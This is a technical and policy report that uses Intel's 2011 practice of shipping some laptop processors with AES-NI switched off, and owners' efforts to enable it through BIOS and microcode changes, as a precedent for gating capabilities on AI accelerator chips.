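# Shipping processors with a feature disabled: the AES-NI precedent and gated capabilities on AI chips

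## How a feature can be built into a chip and switched off

A processor can contain working circuits that its owner cannot use. Chip makers sell such parts because one design with some pieces turned off costs less than several designs, and because turning off a faulty piece lets them sell the rest of the chip. A feature can also be switched off from outside the chip by firmware, the software stored on a device that starts it and sets its configuration. In 2011 several laptop makers sold computers with Intel processors whose instructions for fast encryption stayed off until the owner installed a firmware update.

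Proposals for governing AI now include the same kind of switch. A manufacturer or a government would withhold or release a capability of an AI chip through the code that starts the chip. In this report, a gated capability is a function that is physically present but works only when a fuse, microcode, firmware, a driver or a licence allows it. The laptops are a small but real example. Ordinary people owned them, and a feature of their finished chips depended on stored software, though little was at stake for anyone but the buyers.

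### What AES-NI adds

Every processor has an instruction set, the list of basic operations it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. An instruction-set extension adds operations to that list, usually so that a program can do in one step what would otherwise take many. Programs written before the extension run without using the new operations. Newer programs first check that the processor offers them by running an instruction named CPUID, which returns feature flags showing which instructions are available.

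The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) scrambles data with a secret key so that only someone with the same key can read it. It protects disks and web traffic, among many other things. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the cipher, which puts each 128-bit block of data through 10, 12 or 14 rounds of substitution and mixing, depending on the length of the key. NIST allows the cipher to run in software, firmware, hardware or any combination of them, so a computer with its AES instructions switched off can still encrypt data, though more slowly and less safely.

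AES-NI, Intel's extension for AES encryption, arrived with the company's 2010 processors. Four of its six instructions carry out the rounds, and the other two help prepare the keys. Gueron (2012), in *Intel® Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) New Instructions Set*, timed them on a pre-production chip. In a mode where the blocks do not depend on each other, encryption with a 128-bit key took 1.38 processor cycles per byte, compared with 19.60 for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. At the test machine's 2.67 GHz, that is roughly 1.9 gigabytes a second with AES-NI and 136 megabytes a second with OpenSSL. When each block depends on the one before it, Gueron puts the gain at only two- to threefold.

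The AES-NI instructions make encryption safer because they avoid the large lookup tables that fast AES software typically uses. The parts of the tables that the software reads depend on the secret key, so a spy program on the same machine can time its own memory reads, infer which parts the encryption touched, and work back towards the key. The AES-NI instructions also take the same time whatever the data, and together these two properties prevent the known attacks of this kind.

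### From reset to driver

When a processor comes out of reset, it reads its fuses, which can each be written only once and record permanent choices. It also starts running microcode, a low-level program that controls how the processor carries out some instructions. The first copy of the microcode comes from read-only memory on the chip. *Microcode updates*, a guide from the open-source firmware project coreboot, says that this copy often contains bugs and that newer machines will hardly start without a replacement.

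The firmware comes next, which on a PC is the BIOS or its successor, UEFI. It is stored in a flash memory chip that keeps its contents when the power is off. *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* (Regenscheid, 2014) describes the firmware's main job as initialising and testing the hardware and then loading the operating system.

Early in this process, the machine loads a microcode update. The firmware holds several updates, and Intel has it pick the one that matches the processor's identifying signature. Many newer Intel processors find the update through a table in flash memory and load it before they execute the firmware's first instruction. On Sandy Bridge, the processor generation in the 2011 laptops, Intel limits this method to machines with a particular security technology enabled. Otherwise, the firmware loads the update itself, and Intel recommends doing so before main memory is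 running.

The firmware also writes settings into the processor's registers, which are small storage cells inside the chip. Privileged software uses one kind, model-specific registers (MSRs), to read or change the processor's configuration. Some MSRs contain a lock bit, and once software sets it, the setting can't be changed until the next reset. Because firmware runs before the operating system, it can choose a setting and lock it before any of the owner's software starts. Microcode loading and register setup can also be interleaved. On Sandy Bridge, for example, coreboot calls for one microcode load before the firmware sets up certain memory registers and another afterward.

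The operating system takes over next. It can also load microcode, and Intel recommends that it do so before recording the feature flags if it has a newer version than the firmware had. One reason an owner might want this, according to Yu, Petkov and Raj in *The Linux Microcode Loader*, is that the computer's maker may have stopped issuing updates. The drivers, the programs through which an operating system uses particular devices, load last. A program can call AES-NI without a driver, but a graphics card or an AI chip does very little until its driver loads.

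### Four places for the switch

A chipmaker can put the switch for a feature in a fuse, in microcode, in a register that firmware sets, or in a driver. These options differ in who controls the switch and how long its setting lasts.

| Where the switch sits | Who can change it | Reversible? | Survives a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | The chip maker; for some fuses, the company that builds the device or its owner | No | Yes |
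| Microcode | The chip maker writes and signs it; firmware or the operating system loads it | Usually, by loading another version, though the chip may refuse an older one | No; the machine loads it again at each start |
| Register set by firmware | Whoever controls the firmware, usually the computer's maker; sometimes the owner, through a set-up menu | Yes, but a lock bit can delay the change until the next reset | No; the firmware writes it again at each start |
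| Driver | The driver's maker; an owner with full control of the operating system can replace or alter it | Yes | The file stays on the disk, and the restriction returns when the driver loads |

The simplest method is a fuse. NVIDIA describes software routines that "blow" a fuse by applying a voltage, after which nobody can restore it. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide for its small Jetson computers explains that a group of fuses with the value 1 (binary 001) can change to 3 (011) or 5 (101), but not to 4 (100), because that would mean turning a 1 back into a 0. A designer can choose whether blowing the fuse turns a feature off or on. Either way, the change is permanent, so a regulator cannot use a single fuse to grant a capability, withdraw it and grant it again.

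Microcode updates can change a processor's features after it has been sold. According to coreboot, Intel's guides for firmware writers define a processor as the silicon together with its microcode update. Intel has used updates to add a new register to processors it had already sold, and it warns programmers that an update may change the feature flags. Intel says that updates will generally not remove capabilities in ways that disrupt running software, and that it will generally announce exceptions. But Yu and colleagues warn that an intermediate version may have removed a feature that programs rely on, which is one reason Linux no longer loads microcode into a running system by default.

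A feature can also depend on more than one of these places. SGX is an Intel feature that shields parts of a program's memory from the rest of the machine. On processors with SGX, the firmware must load the microcode update again on every logical processor late in the start-up, and the update may check the memory configuration as it loads. Intel warns that SGX may be unavailable if the firmware skips this step, so the computer's maker can leave the feature off by omission even when the silicon is complete and the microcode is available.

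A restart generally clears both a microcode update and a register setting, but an owner would hardly notice, because the firmware restores both within moments. The copy in flash memory persists, so a lock of this sort is about as strong as the protection around that copy. Its strength also depends on the chip's default. If the feature is on by default, removing the instruction that turns it off is enough to defeat the lock.

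### Signatures, versions and proof

Signed firmware carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key, normally the manufacturer, can produce. Before installing an update, the device checks the signature with a matching public key it already holds, and rejects anything altered or forged. Intel's processors run the same kind of check on microcode.

Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware signed by an approved key. PCs extend the check to the software that loads the operating system. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware compares each program with a list of allowed signatures and a list of forbidden ones, and in full checking mode a program on neither list does not run. On its Jetson boards, NVIDIA starts the check in the chip itself, using keys stored in write-once fuses.

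A device with rollback protection records a firmware version in a counter that can only go up, and it blocks any firmware older than that version. Without this protection, an owner could avoid a new restriction by reinstalling earlier firmware, which would still pass the signature check because the manufacturer signed it.

Attestation is a report of a device's state, signed with a key held inside the device so that someone elsewhere can check it. Secure boot acts locally and does not provide this. NSA notes that proof for an outside party has to come from a separate component, the Trusted Platform Module, which records the secure-boot settings and can sign a statement that includes them. The gap mattered with BlackLotus, malware that attacked the Windows start-up and left machines indicating that secure boot was active and enforcing when enforcement had already failed.

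Engineers developed these tools mainly to protect owners from attackers, and the exceptions in the guidance reflect that purpose. Regenscheid allows servers to accept unsigned firmware from an administrator who is physically at the machine, lets administrators turn off rollback protection, and does not try to prevent someone from replacing the firmware chip. The NSA says the goal of secure boot is to limit start-up to software that the system's owner trusts. A rule about AI chips would instead have to bind the person at the machine. A signature check can work against an owner as well as a thief, provided the owner has no approved key and cannot bypass the check by modifying the hardware. But meeting the existing guidance does not show that a design would hold up against its owner.

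### AI chips and the aims of gating

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and it does many of these operations at once. Many accelerators are graphics processors or close descendants of them. In a data centre they sit beside an ordinary processor, which sends them work through a driver. Fast links join them into groups, because training a large model can take many thousands of chips. Accelerators have their own fuses and firmware. The guidance above only partly covers them, because Regenscheid excludes firmware on add-in cards, where an accelerator's firmware is often stored.

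A switch on an AI accelerator could cap its arithmetic speed, slow its links to other chips or disable it entirely. An accelerator without its fast arithmetic units could still compute, just as a laptop without AES-NI can still encrypt. But accelerator buyers pay mostly for speed, so slowing an accelerator down removes much more of its value than disabling AES-NI removes from a laptop.

One of three aims that gating could serve in governance is to let a manufacturer sell a reduced version of a chip, for instance one whose links are slow enough to fall below an export threshold. The disabled feature has to stay off for the life of the chip, and nobody ever needs to turn it back on, so a fuse is the natural choice.

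A chip whose capability is released under licence leaves the factory restricted, and the buyer gets full performance after meeting some condition, perhaps for a limited time. In offline licensing, for example, a chip runs only for the amount of work that a signed licence allows. This approach also requires someone to issue keys or licences and keep them from leaking, because the chip must unlock for the right customer while identical chips owned by others stay locked.

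Diverted chips, which a manufacturer sold lawfully but which later reached a buyer the law excludes, are the hardest of these to disable. The holder will not install an update that turns the chip off, and can keep the machine disconnected from any network that might deliver one. This pushes designers towards chips that stop working unless their permission is renewed, but such a chip can also stop working for an honest owner whose renewal is late.

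The 2011 laptops come closest to the release of a withheld capability, with the large difference that their owners wanted the update. The only reason anyone had to bypass the switch was to turn the feature on, and no authority depended on its staying off. To enforce a rule, a switch of this kind would have to keep the feature off even when the owner has the chip in hand, money to spend and a reason to turn it on. Someone who does not own the chip would also need a way to check that the feature was still off.

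## What buyers, Intel and laptop makers reported in 2011

Intel launched its Sandy Bridge laptop processors in January 2011. *Intel's Sandy Bridge i7-2820QM* (Walton, 2011) listed the retail models separately from four slower ones that Intel sold only to laptop makers. The retail models included the quad-core i7-2720QM, at an estimated $378. Three of the four slower models, the i7-2630QM, i7-2635QM and i5-2410M, later needed an update before AES-NI worked.

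Early buyers had trouble finding out whether these chips had AES-NI. On Intel's support forum, AVI could not find the i7-2630QM on Intel's list of second-generation processors. Another buyer there had bought a laptop expecting AES-NI, but Intel's identification tool reported that it was missing. Brandon Z., who had a new HP dv7 with the same processor, asked whether it needed a software patch. The reply included an apology for the confusion and a link to Intel's product page, which another user took to mean that only the quad-core models numbered 27xx and above had AES-NI. In the comments on a Tom's Hardware review, *Core i7-2820QM*, a reader pointed out that the review listed AES-NI for the i7-2630QM while Intel's comparison page did not. The reader asked which was right, because the answer might save $378.

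At this point Intel was saying that the i7-2635QM did not support AES-NI, and reviewers repeated this. In March, Shimpi, Klug and Gowri (2011), in *The MacBook Pro Review (13 & 15-inch)*, listed "No" for AES-NI on the 2.0 GHz MacBook Pro, which used that chip, and "Yes" for the two faster 15-inch models. symbion (2011), in *Is AES-NI enabled in Macbook Pro 2011 2.0Ghz (CPU Intel i7 2635QM)*, recalled that Intel's page for the chip showed no AES-NI around April, and found on 3 July that it did. The April date rests on one person's memory, but the early replies on Intel's forum are consistent with it. A laptop bought in March still had the same silicon in July, so the revision was to what Intel said about the chip.

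### Looking for the missing instructions

The fullest account is a Notebook Review forum thread that began on 31 May 2011, *AES-NI support in TrueCrypt (Sandy Bridge problem)* (Skywise, 2011). Skywise had just bought an ASUS G73SW laptop, largely for AES-NI. The reseller, XoticPC, had replaced the usual processor with an i7-2720QM, which Intel did list as having the feature.

TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program that uses AES-NI where it can, found no hardware acceleration. CPU-Z, a free program that lists a processor's features, did not show AES. Intel's Processor Identification Utility showed the feature as unsupported. An Intel demonstration program ran with older instructions and shut down when Skywise tried to switch it to the AES instructions. The laptop's set-up menu had no option for the feature.

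Forum members first suspected the chip. Some resellers kept prices down by fitting engineering samples, which are pre-production processors. One owner had found that Intel made two sample versions of the i7-2820QM under the same part number, and only one had AES-NI. But Intel's tool, which should have flagged a sample, did not flag Skywise's processor, and TrueCrypt used AES-NI on another member's i7-2920XM. The remaining explanation was the G73SW's firmware.

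All of this evidence comes from people who found a feature missing and complained in public. Nobody counted the affected machines, and owners who never encrypted a disk had little reason to check. The posts are still decent evidence that AES-NI was off on particular laptops, because the checks are easy to repeat and several unrelated programs gave the same result. They are weaker evidence of what the companies said, because nearly all the replies from vendors' support desks were reported secondhand by customers, who were usually annoyed.

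### Two causes for the same symptom

Other owners of ASUS laptops and a Lenovo IdeaPad Y570, all with an i7-2630QM, joined the thread and saw exactly what Skywise saw. There were really two problems, but it was natural to treat them as one, and people still confuse them.

Intel publishes a specification update for computer makers that lists every model of these processors with its known faults. In the April 2016 revision, Intel marks AES-NI as enabled on the i7-2720QM but not on the i7-2630QM, although both have the same silicon revision and identifying signature (Intel, 2016).

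| | i7-2720QM | i7-2630QM |
|---|---|---|
| How Intel sold it | Retail, at about $378 | Only to laptop makers |
| Base speed | 2.2 GHz | 2.0 GHz |
| Silicon revision and signature | D-2, 000206A7 | D-2, 000206A7 |
| AES-NI in the specification update | Marked as enabled | Not marked as enabled |
| What a laptop needed for AES-NI to work | Firmware that left the feature on | Firmware that left the feature on, and a configuration update from Intel |

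An i7-2720QM therefore came from Intel ready to use AES-NI, and only the laptop's firmware could be keeping it off. The i7-2630QM needed something more, which Intel described in a footnote to its product pages. "Some products can support AES New Instructions with a Processor Configuration update," Intel wrote, and it named eight models:

- i7-2630QM and i7-2635QM
- i7-2670QM and i7-2675QM
- i5-2410M and i5-2415M
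- i5-2430M and i5-2435M

Owners were to ask the laptop maker for a BIOS with the latest update. The footnote does not explain what a "Processor Configuration update" is or why these models needed one. MSI (2014), which made several of the affected laptops, wrote on its support page that the i7-2630QM supports AES from microcode version 1A onward, so owners should install the latest BIOS and check the version it shows.

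The footnote confused some people whose processors it didn't cover. In a forum thread titled *Intel i7 930 and AES NI*, a buyer who had read it asked what to do about an older desktop processor, and learned that no BIOS update could enable AES-NI on it. TrueCrypt's developers warned in their manual that some processors on Intel's list of AES-NI chips had the feature only after the BIOS update, and named the same models.

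Intel never made its documents agree. Five years later, the specification update still did not mark AES-NI as enabled on the three footnote models it lists, and it omitted the other five. When Teazle, a G73SW owner, asked on Intel's forum whether some i7-2630QM chips lacked the feature, the reply cited another document, the datasheet for the whole processor family, which lists AES-NI support for the family.

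Intel tends to count microcode as part of the processor, and the specification update treats a chip without the latest microcode as operating out of specification, so a properly updated i7-2630QM should have had the mark. This counts against the explanation that the specification update describes a chip as it leaves the factory while the product page describes what it can do once updated.

Intel's product page could also list AES-NI as missing when it was present. A user in the FreeBSD forum thread *Intel i5 2410M* had read there that the chip lacked AES-NI, then found the feature working on the laptop.

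### What the laptop makers answered

ASUS drew most of the complaints, and its answers were inconsistent. Intel's support staff told a G73SW owner in Skywise's thread that the laptop's i7-2630QM processor should have AES-NI. ASUS told the same owner that none of its notebooks supported the instructions because of "a U.S. regulation", and that the processor was an ordinary one, so the limitation came from the BIOS. This reply came through a local support office, from someone who was not a technician. XoticPC also asked ASUS on Skywise's behalf, and Skywise took the response to mean that ASUS was unwilling to spend resources on the firmware.

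Then another owner of an ASUS laptop with an i7-2630QM telephoned Intel. The representative confirmed that the chip supported AES-NI and said that "whether or not it is enabled" was up to the laptop maker. The owner went back to ASUS, which supplied an updated BIOS image, and AES-NI started working. In a MacRumors forum thread about the MacBook Pro, someone, quite possibly the same person, also reported that an ASUS update had enabled AES-NI on an i7-2630QM.

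Despite this success, ASUS customers still got different answers. In April 2012 ASUS support told leipie (2012) that the processor had the instructions but the laptop's BIOS did not support them, and that the only option was to wait for an update. In *G74Sx AES-NI not available*, CypherDragon asked about a laptop with the i7-2670QM and was told to send it in for service. Another customer in the same thread quoted an ASUS e-mail that promised AES-NI in the next BIOS version but gave no date. A third poster had a different model, the N53SN, for which ASUS had released a BIOS with AES-NI less than three weeks earlier.

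*G74SX BIOS v.204*, a post by Clarkis117, gives the best account of what happened inside ASUS. Clarkis117 had bought a G74SX in March 2012 and needed AES-NI for cryptography work at college. After about three months of calls and complaints, an ASUS customer-loyalty employee e-mailed the owner a BIOS that was supposed to enable the feature. The post reproduces the e-mail, which credits one colleague, who had been pushing for the revision since September, with getting it made at all. According to Clarkis117, ASUS never put the file on its support site, so the owner posted it for others. Some readers were reluctant to install firmware from a stranger's storage account.

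Nobody answered symbion's request for a test on Apple's 2.0 GHz MacBook Pro. But a buyer of the Mac mini Server, which used the same i7-2635QM processor, checked for AES-NI under Linux and then with TrueCrypt under Apple's operating system, and didn't find it either time. The buyer had chosen the machine for that feature and returned it. In November, *Apple 15-inch MacBook Pro (Late 2011) Review* (Shimpi, 2011) listed AES-NI as present on the new entry-level model. Shimpi inferred from a benchmark that its processor was probably the i7-2675QM, one of the eight in Intel's footnote. If both the listing and the inference are right, Apple shipped that machine with the update already in place. The record contains no explanation from Apple for the earlier machines, and none from Lenovo or HP.

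Some ASUS owners gave up on official firmware. Teazle said ASUS had refused to provide a BIOS with AES-NI for the G73SW, but eventually got the feature working on an i7-2630QM with a user-modified BIOS. Skywise warned that a mistake with a modified BIOS could leave a computer unable to start.

### Why the feature was off

The vendors' surviving statements contain no documented reason for disabling AES-NI. Owners and reviewers proposed their own theories, some more credible than others.

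Product segmentation, which means disabling features in cheaper models to give buyers a reason to choose more expensive ones, is the best-supported explanation. Shimpi and colleagues blamed Intel for using AES-NI as "a differentiating feature between parts". Intel's specification update is consistent with this, because it marks two other features on the i7-2720QM but not on the i7-2630QM. One gives virtual machines direct access to devices, and the other verifies a secure start-up. Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s Second-Gen Core CPUs* notes that Intel also shipped Core i3 processors of both generations with AES-NI disabled.

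Segmentation explains Intel's "no" in early 2011 much better than its "yes" in July. If Intel could charge more for AES-NI, it would have little reason to give the feature to people who had already bought the cheaper chip. Skywise suggested a commercial motive, since AMD was about to release Bulldozer processors with their own AES instructions. That is plausible, but it is a customer's guess. Segmentation by Intel also cannot explain the case of Skywise's own laptop, because Intel sold its processor, the i7-2720QM, as a chip with AES-NI.

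The owner who later got the BIOS from ASUS theorized that laptop makers had turned AES-NI off at Intel's request until a microcode fix was ready. MSI's page confirms that new microcode was necessary on the i7-2630QM, but an owner couldn't tell from this whether Intel had repaired a fault or lifted a sales restriction, because both arrive as new microcode. The list of known faults in Intel's specification update gives the theory little support. Only two entries name AES instructions in their titles, and both concern the error signal a program may get after supplying an illegal value. They apply equally to the i7-2720QM, and Intel had no plans to fix them. An undisclosed fault remains possible.

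Two cases from 2010, both on servers with the previous generation of processors, suggest that some firmware turned AES-NI off by mistake. In *R410/510/610/710 BIOS version 1.4.7 buggy for westmere* (2010), a Dell customer reported that the set-up screen showed AES-NI as enabled while the firmware was turning it off. Going back to an older BIOS restored it. The customer thought the BIOS writer had misread Intel's documentation. In *AES NI vs BIOS settings* (2010), the owner of a Supermicro board found that the operating system detected AES-NI only when the menu setting was "disabled". A similar mistake could explain why an i7-2720QM lacked AES-NI, though nobody showed that ASUS had made one.

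Another possibility is that ASUS never expected Skywise's machine to have that processor. Skywise observed that the G73 did not normally come with a chip that had AES-NI. Firmware written for the i7-2630QM might leave the feature off for every processor, and ASUS would have had no reason to notice until a reseller fitted a better one.

Neglect is a good explanation for why the feature stayed off, though it does little to explain why it was off originally. ASUS could produce working firmware, since it gave some to at least one owner in 2011 and released it for the N53SN. Yet the G74SX file existed only because one employee kept asking for it. In January 2014, javex still had no AES-NI and was considering a modified BIOS, according to *AES-NI not working on Core i7-2670QM (ASUS N55S)* (2014). These were consumer laptops, some of them sold for gaming, and a reader of the G74SX thread asked what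 the owner of a gaming machine would gain from faster encryption. A company with newer models to support could easily give such a request low priority.

"U.S. regulation" is the weakest explanation. It rests on one support agent's remark, relayed by a customer. Skywise immediately replied that if American rules forbade AES-NI in laptops, no laptop maker could offer it, but others did. ASUS then offered it too. Whether export law could have affected the switch in some narrower way is a separate legal question, but no other vendor reply in these accounts mentions regulation.

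Intel probably withheld AES-NI from its cheaper laptop chips to protect sales of the more expensive ones, then allowed it by July 2011 but left delivery to laptop makers, who saw little reason to hurry. A firmware mistake or oversight would also be needed to explain the i7-2720QM cases. None of this is documented, and an internal memo from Intel or ASUS could disprove it.

### Who was supposed to fix it

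Before the owner of an i7-2630QM could use AES-NI, Intel had to write the microcode and the laptop maker had to release it in a BIOS for that exact model. Intel wrote the microcode and then sent owners to the laptop maker. The page with the footnote led people to expect AES-NI but did not commit anyone to providing it. On that page, Intel disclaimed any warranty about the accuracy of its information or the availability of features, and told buyers to check with the system vendor.

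ASUS had named the processor when selling its laptops. One owner argued in a complaint that ASUS's specification mentioned no restriction on that processor, so the laptop should have every feature Intel listed for it. The owner expected an apology at most, and was thinking of going to a consumer-protection office rather than to court. The argument is fair, but it depends on an Intel web page that changed after many of the laptops went on sale, and a laptop bought in March matched the page as it stood that month.

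AI chips also often reach their users through a server maker. If releasing a capability depended on that company's firmware, a customer entitled to the capability could wait indefinitely for it unless a contract or rule required someone to deliver the update.

Resellers were the most accommodating, perhaps because they could lose the sale. Forum members repeatedly told Skywise to go back to XoticPC, which did take the question to ASUS. The owner of the i7-2820QM engineering sample did better. The reseller offered $150 back, a free change of processor or a full refund, and finally a replacement laptop with a production chip. Skywise cautioned that even the replacement might not have working AES-NI, since a new processor would not fix a problem in the laptop's firmware.

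## How the AES-NI switch works and how its state can be tested

The owners who modified their firmware were trying to change two bits in MSR_FEATURE_CONFIG, the model-specific register that controls AES-NI on Intel processors of this period. The register's hexadecimal address is 0x13C.

The AES-NI switch was hard to find. In May 2010, the owner of the Supermicro board asked about AES-NI on a FreeBSD mailing list. Konstantin Belousov, who wrote FreeBSD's AES-NI driver, replied that he had searched the model-specific registers for a bit that controlled the instructions and found none, according to *AES NI vs BIOS settings*.

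### Two bits in register 0x13C

Intel's *Model-Specific Registers (MSRs)* defines two of the register's 64 bits and reserves the rest. If both bits are 1, the AES instructions are unavailable until the next reset; otherwise they are available. Intel does not explain what each bit does separately, but Kogler, Weber and colleagues worked it out on a newer Intel chip in *Finding and Exploiting CPU Features using MSR Templating*. Bit 1 selects "off", but the processor ignores it until software sets bit 0, which is also the lock.

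| Bit 1, bit 0 | AES-NI | Can software still change the setting? |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | On | Yes |
| 10 | On, because "off" has not yet taken effect | Yes |
| 01 | On | Not before a reset |
| 11 | Off | Not before a reset |

AES-NI is therefore on unless something turns it off. Intel sold Skywise's i7-2720QM with the instructions enabled. If the register disabled them on that machine, ASUS's firmware must have contained code that wrote 11, because firmware that never touches the register leaves them working.

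Each core has its own copy of the register, so a quad-core laptop chip has four. The setting lasts until the next reset, but Intel's lock for virtualization features can last longer. Intel's *Model-Specific Registers (MSRs)* specifies that the lock's register keeps its contents through a reset as long as the power stays on.

### Why open firmware sets the lock

The open-source project coreboot sets the AES-NI lock even though it has no expensive laptops to protect from competition with cheaper ones. Niewöhner (2020), in *soc/intel/cnl*, added the lock for another generation of Intel chips to prevent unintended changes, as Intel's manual suggests. Intel's concern is that a privileged program could accidentally write 11, which would turn the instructions off until the next reset. Firmware prevents this by writing 01 first.

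The lock bit that shut out the ASUS owners can also protect an owner's encryption. It does this when the bit beside it is 0, but keeps the owner from using the instructions when that bit is 1. Intel's *AESNI feature* (2017), reference code for firmware writers, sets the lock in both cases, writing 01 to enable AES-NI and 11 to disable it.

Each core has its own copy of the register that holds these two bits, but coreboot's code for Sandy Bridge and the generation before it treated the register as shared by the whole processor. Niewöhner (2020), in *cpu/intel/model_{2065x,206ax}: fix AES-NI locking*, moved the step that sets the bits into the code that starts each core. Two threads can share a core and its register, and a second write after AES-NI is off would cause an error, so Intel's reference code writes from only one thread per core.

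Another coreboot change was meant to skip processors without AES-NI, but the code was missing a "not". Pons (*cpu/intel/common*) explained in a review that the firmware tried to set the lock only on processors that lacked the feature, which caused an error and stopped them from starting. Rudolph's fix (*cpu/intel/common*) changed one line. Viard de Galbert's earlier code for an Intel Atom server chip (*soc/intel/denverton_ns*) made this check correctly. People quickly notice a machine that will not start, but firmware that silently turns off an instruction can stay in use for months.

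Anyone who builds coreboot can also leave the lock off. Niewöhner's *cpu/intel/common* added a build option for this, intended for testing and debugging, with the lock on by default. So the lock restricts software that runs after the firmware, but not whoever builds the firmware.

### The microcode condition on the i7-2630QM

Enabling AES-NI on the i7-2630QM required both a register change and newer microcode. Teazle, whose ASUS G73SW had this processor, edited a BIOS image to write 1 to the register instead of its default of 3 (01 instead of 11 in binary), but AES-NI stayed off. The BIOS also contained microcode revision 15, and Teazle found that the processor needed revision 1A or later. The instructions worked once newer microcode was also loaded.

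A laptop with an i7-2630QM therefore needed microcode revision 1A or later, and firmware that did not set the register to 11. The revision numbers are hexadecimal, so 1A comes right after 19. There is little evidence for the microcode condition, but it is good. Teazle's account compares one machine before and after the microcode changed, and MSI, which had no obvious reason to invent a threshold, published the same number. Loading newer microcode from the operating system would not have helped if the laptop's firmware had already locked the register at 11.

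javex had revision 18 on an i7-2670QM, and the AES flag was missing there too. That fits the same threshold, although MSI's page concerns only the i7-2630QM and javex did not report the value of the register.

Turning AES-NI off on the Supermicro board, which had a processor of the 2010 generation, also removed the flag for PCLMULQDQ, an instruction useful in some kinds of authenticated encryption. The flag list from javex's laptop still included PCLMULQDQ and lacked only AES. The lists alone don't show whether the register has a narrower effect on the laptop's Sandy Bridge processor or something else, such as the old microcode, was hiding AES there.

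Teazle's discovery may also explain why AES-NI was disabled on Skywise's laptop, which was the same ASUS model. If Skywise's BIOS also wrote 11, it would have turned off AES-NI on a processor that needed no special microcode. This is the most likely explanation so far, but it assumes that the two laptops had similar BIOS versions, and it doesn't explain why ASUS chose that value.

### What the switch does not check

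The register does not check whether the owner is entitled to AES-NI. Intel's reference code takes a single true-or-false value and writes the matching bits without looking for a licence, a key or a serial number. On HPE servers, administrators open the server security menu, choose "Enabled" or "Disabled", and save, according to HPE's *Enabling or disabling processor AES-NI support*.

The microcode condition is stricter because only Intel can sign an update. But a valid signature proves only that Intel wrote the file. The same update works on every processor with the matching identifying signature, so it is not tied to one machine or customer. Teazle installed newer microcode without ASUS's help, and the processor accepted it.

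The register also holds only the present setting, with no record of who chose it or when. If someone turned AES-NI off for a month and then back on, the register would look the same afterwards. A computer maker could have its firmware log changes made in the menu, but different firmware could leave out the log.

These are not defects in Intel's design, because administrators have routine reasons to turn AES-NI on or off. In 2012 another customer in the Dell thread, *R410/510/610/710 BIOS version 1.4.7 buggy for westmere*, asked how to turn it off because of trouble with vMotion, VMware's tool for moving a running virtual machine to another server. Such moves need servers that offer the same instructions. Asking Intel's permission for each change would have been a nuisance, and nobody outside the company that owned the servers had any stake in whether AES-NI was on.

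A government that wanted to license a capability would need almost everything this design omits. The laptop owners needed the right microcode and had to edit the BIOS without ruining the machine, which was difficult. Once one person had made a working file for a model, others with that model could install it.

### Registers missing from the manuals

Register 0x13C appears in Intel's manual, but Kogler and colleagues searched for undocumented registers, using a program they call MSRevelio. It tries to read from and write to all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible register addresses. The processor raises an error where no register exists, so the successful attempts produce a list of registers. The program then extracts the registers described in Intel's and AMD's published manuals and compares them with that list.

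Next, the program monitors each register's value over time. A register whose value keeps changing is probably a counter or a sensor, while a steady one may hold settings. The program then flips various combinations of undocumented bits in the steady registers and checks whether any of 124 common instructions behave differently.

The researchers ran the full search on five processors. On the one AMD chip, a Ryzen Threadripper 1920X, 4,876 of 5,244 registers (93%) were undocumented. An Intel server chip, the Xeon Silver 4208, had 647 undocumented registers out of 1,109. On the other three, all Intel desktop chips, the share was between a fifth and just over a quarter.

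These counts greatly overstate the number of hidden switches. On the AMD chip, about 97% of the steady undocumented registers that seemed writable ignored what the program wrote. The search found seven bits that affected instructions, six of them in registers that the manuals partly described. The finding that AMD leaves more registers undocumented than it documents also rests on a single model. But the search could easily miss a setting that affected something other than the tested instructions, such as the speed of a link to another chip. A buyer cannot rely on the manuals to list every way a processor can be restricted, and this kind of search finds only some of the rest.

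Kogler and colleagues also showed that software with enough control over a machine could turn AES-NI off while it was running.

To match registers to menu settings, they changed one BIOS option at a time and looked for registers whose values changed. This linked the AES-NI option to bit 1 of register 0x13C. Some other options did not do what their labels suggested. Turning off "Hardware Prefetcher" left one of the prefetchers running, and "MachineCheck" changed a bit that, judging by coreboot's source code and a Linux patch, enables SGX, Intel's protected-memory feature.

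### When the menu is wrong

A Dell customer reported the same problem with AES-NI itself in September 2010. The customer's R410 servers had Intel L5640 processors, which support the instructions. In BIOS version 1.4.7, the AES-NI field on the set-up screen showed "enabled" and could not be changed, but the processor's feature flags did not include AES-NI. The customer traced this to the BIOS, which always set both bits of register 0x13C. Version 1.3.9 left the register alone, and the instructions worked when the customer went back to it.

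A month later, the owner of a Dell M610 reported the same fault. AES-NI worked with BIOS 2.0.11, but with 2.1.15 the Linux kernel no longer detected it, although the menu still showed "enabled". Going back to 2.0.11 restored it. On 1 January 2011 the owner quoted a release note for a newer BIOS, which was meant to "ensure BIOS has enabled processor AES-NI" before starting the operating system. The fix came up to four months after the first report.

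This is strong evidence for the register explanation, because the BIOS changed while the processor and operating system stayed the same, and two people got the same result on different servers. The workaround was possible only because Dell's servers accepted older firmware. If Dell had used rollback protection to block it, both customers would have had to wait for the fix.

The M610 later produced the opposite mistake. In *AES-NI shows Disabled* (dell3237, 2013), a customer had sixteen of these servers with the same BIOS version, and one showed AES-NI as disabled. A Dell employee explained that an older BIOS had always shown "disabled" whatever the true state, so the menu might be wrong again.

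This time the menu was right. dell3237 first checked from a virtual machine running CentOS 5, an old version of Linux, and saw no AES flag, but CentOS 5 did not show the flag on the other servers either. CentOS 6 showed it on those servers but not on the odd one out. Resetting the BIOS changed nothing, and nobody in the thread identified the cause. Four years later, the owner of a different Dell server with a similar symptom reported in the thread that a new motherboard had fixed it. A hardware fault can therefore look just like a locked feature, and no firmware update will fix it.

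### Reading the flag and running the instruction

An owner who doesn't trust the menu can check whether AES-NI is enabled by reading the feature flag, trying to run an AES instruction, or timing some encryption. Reading the flag is easiest. Linux lists the flags in a text file, and CPU-Z or Intel's identification tool shows them on Windows.

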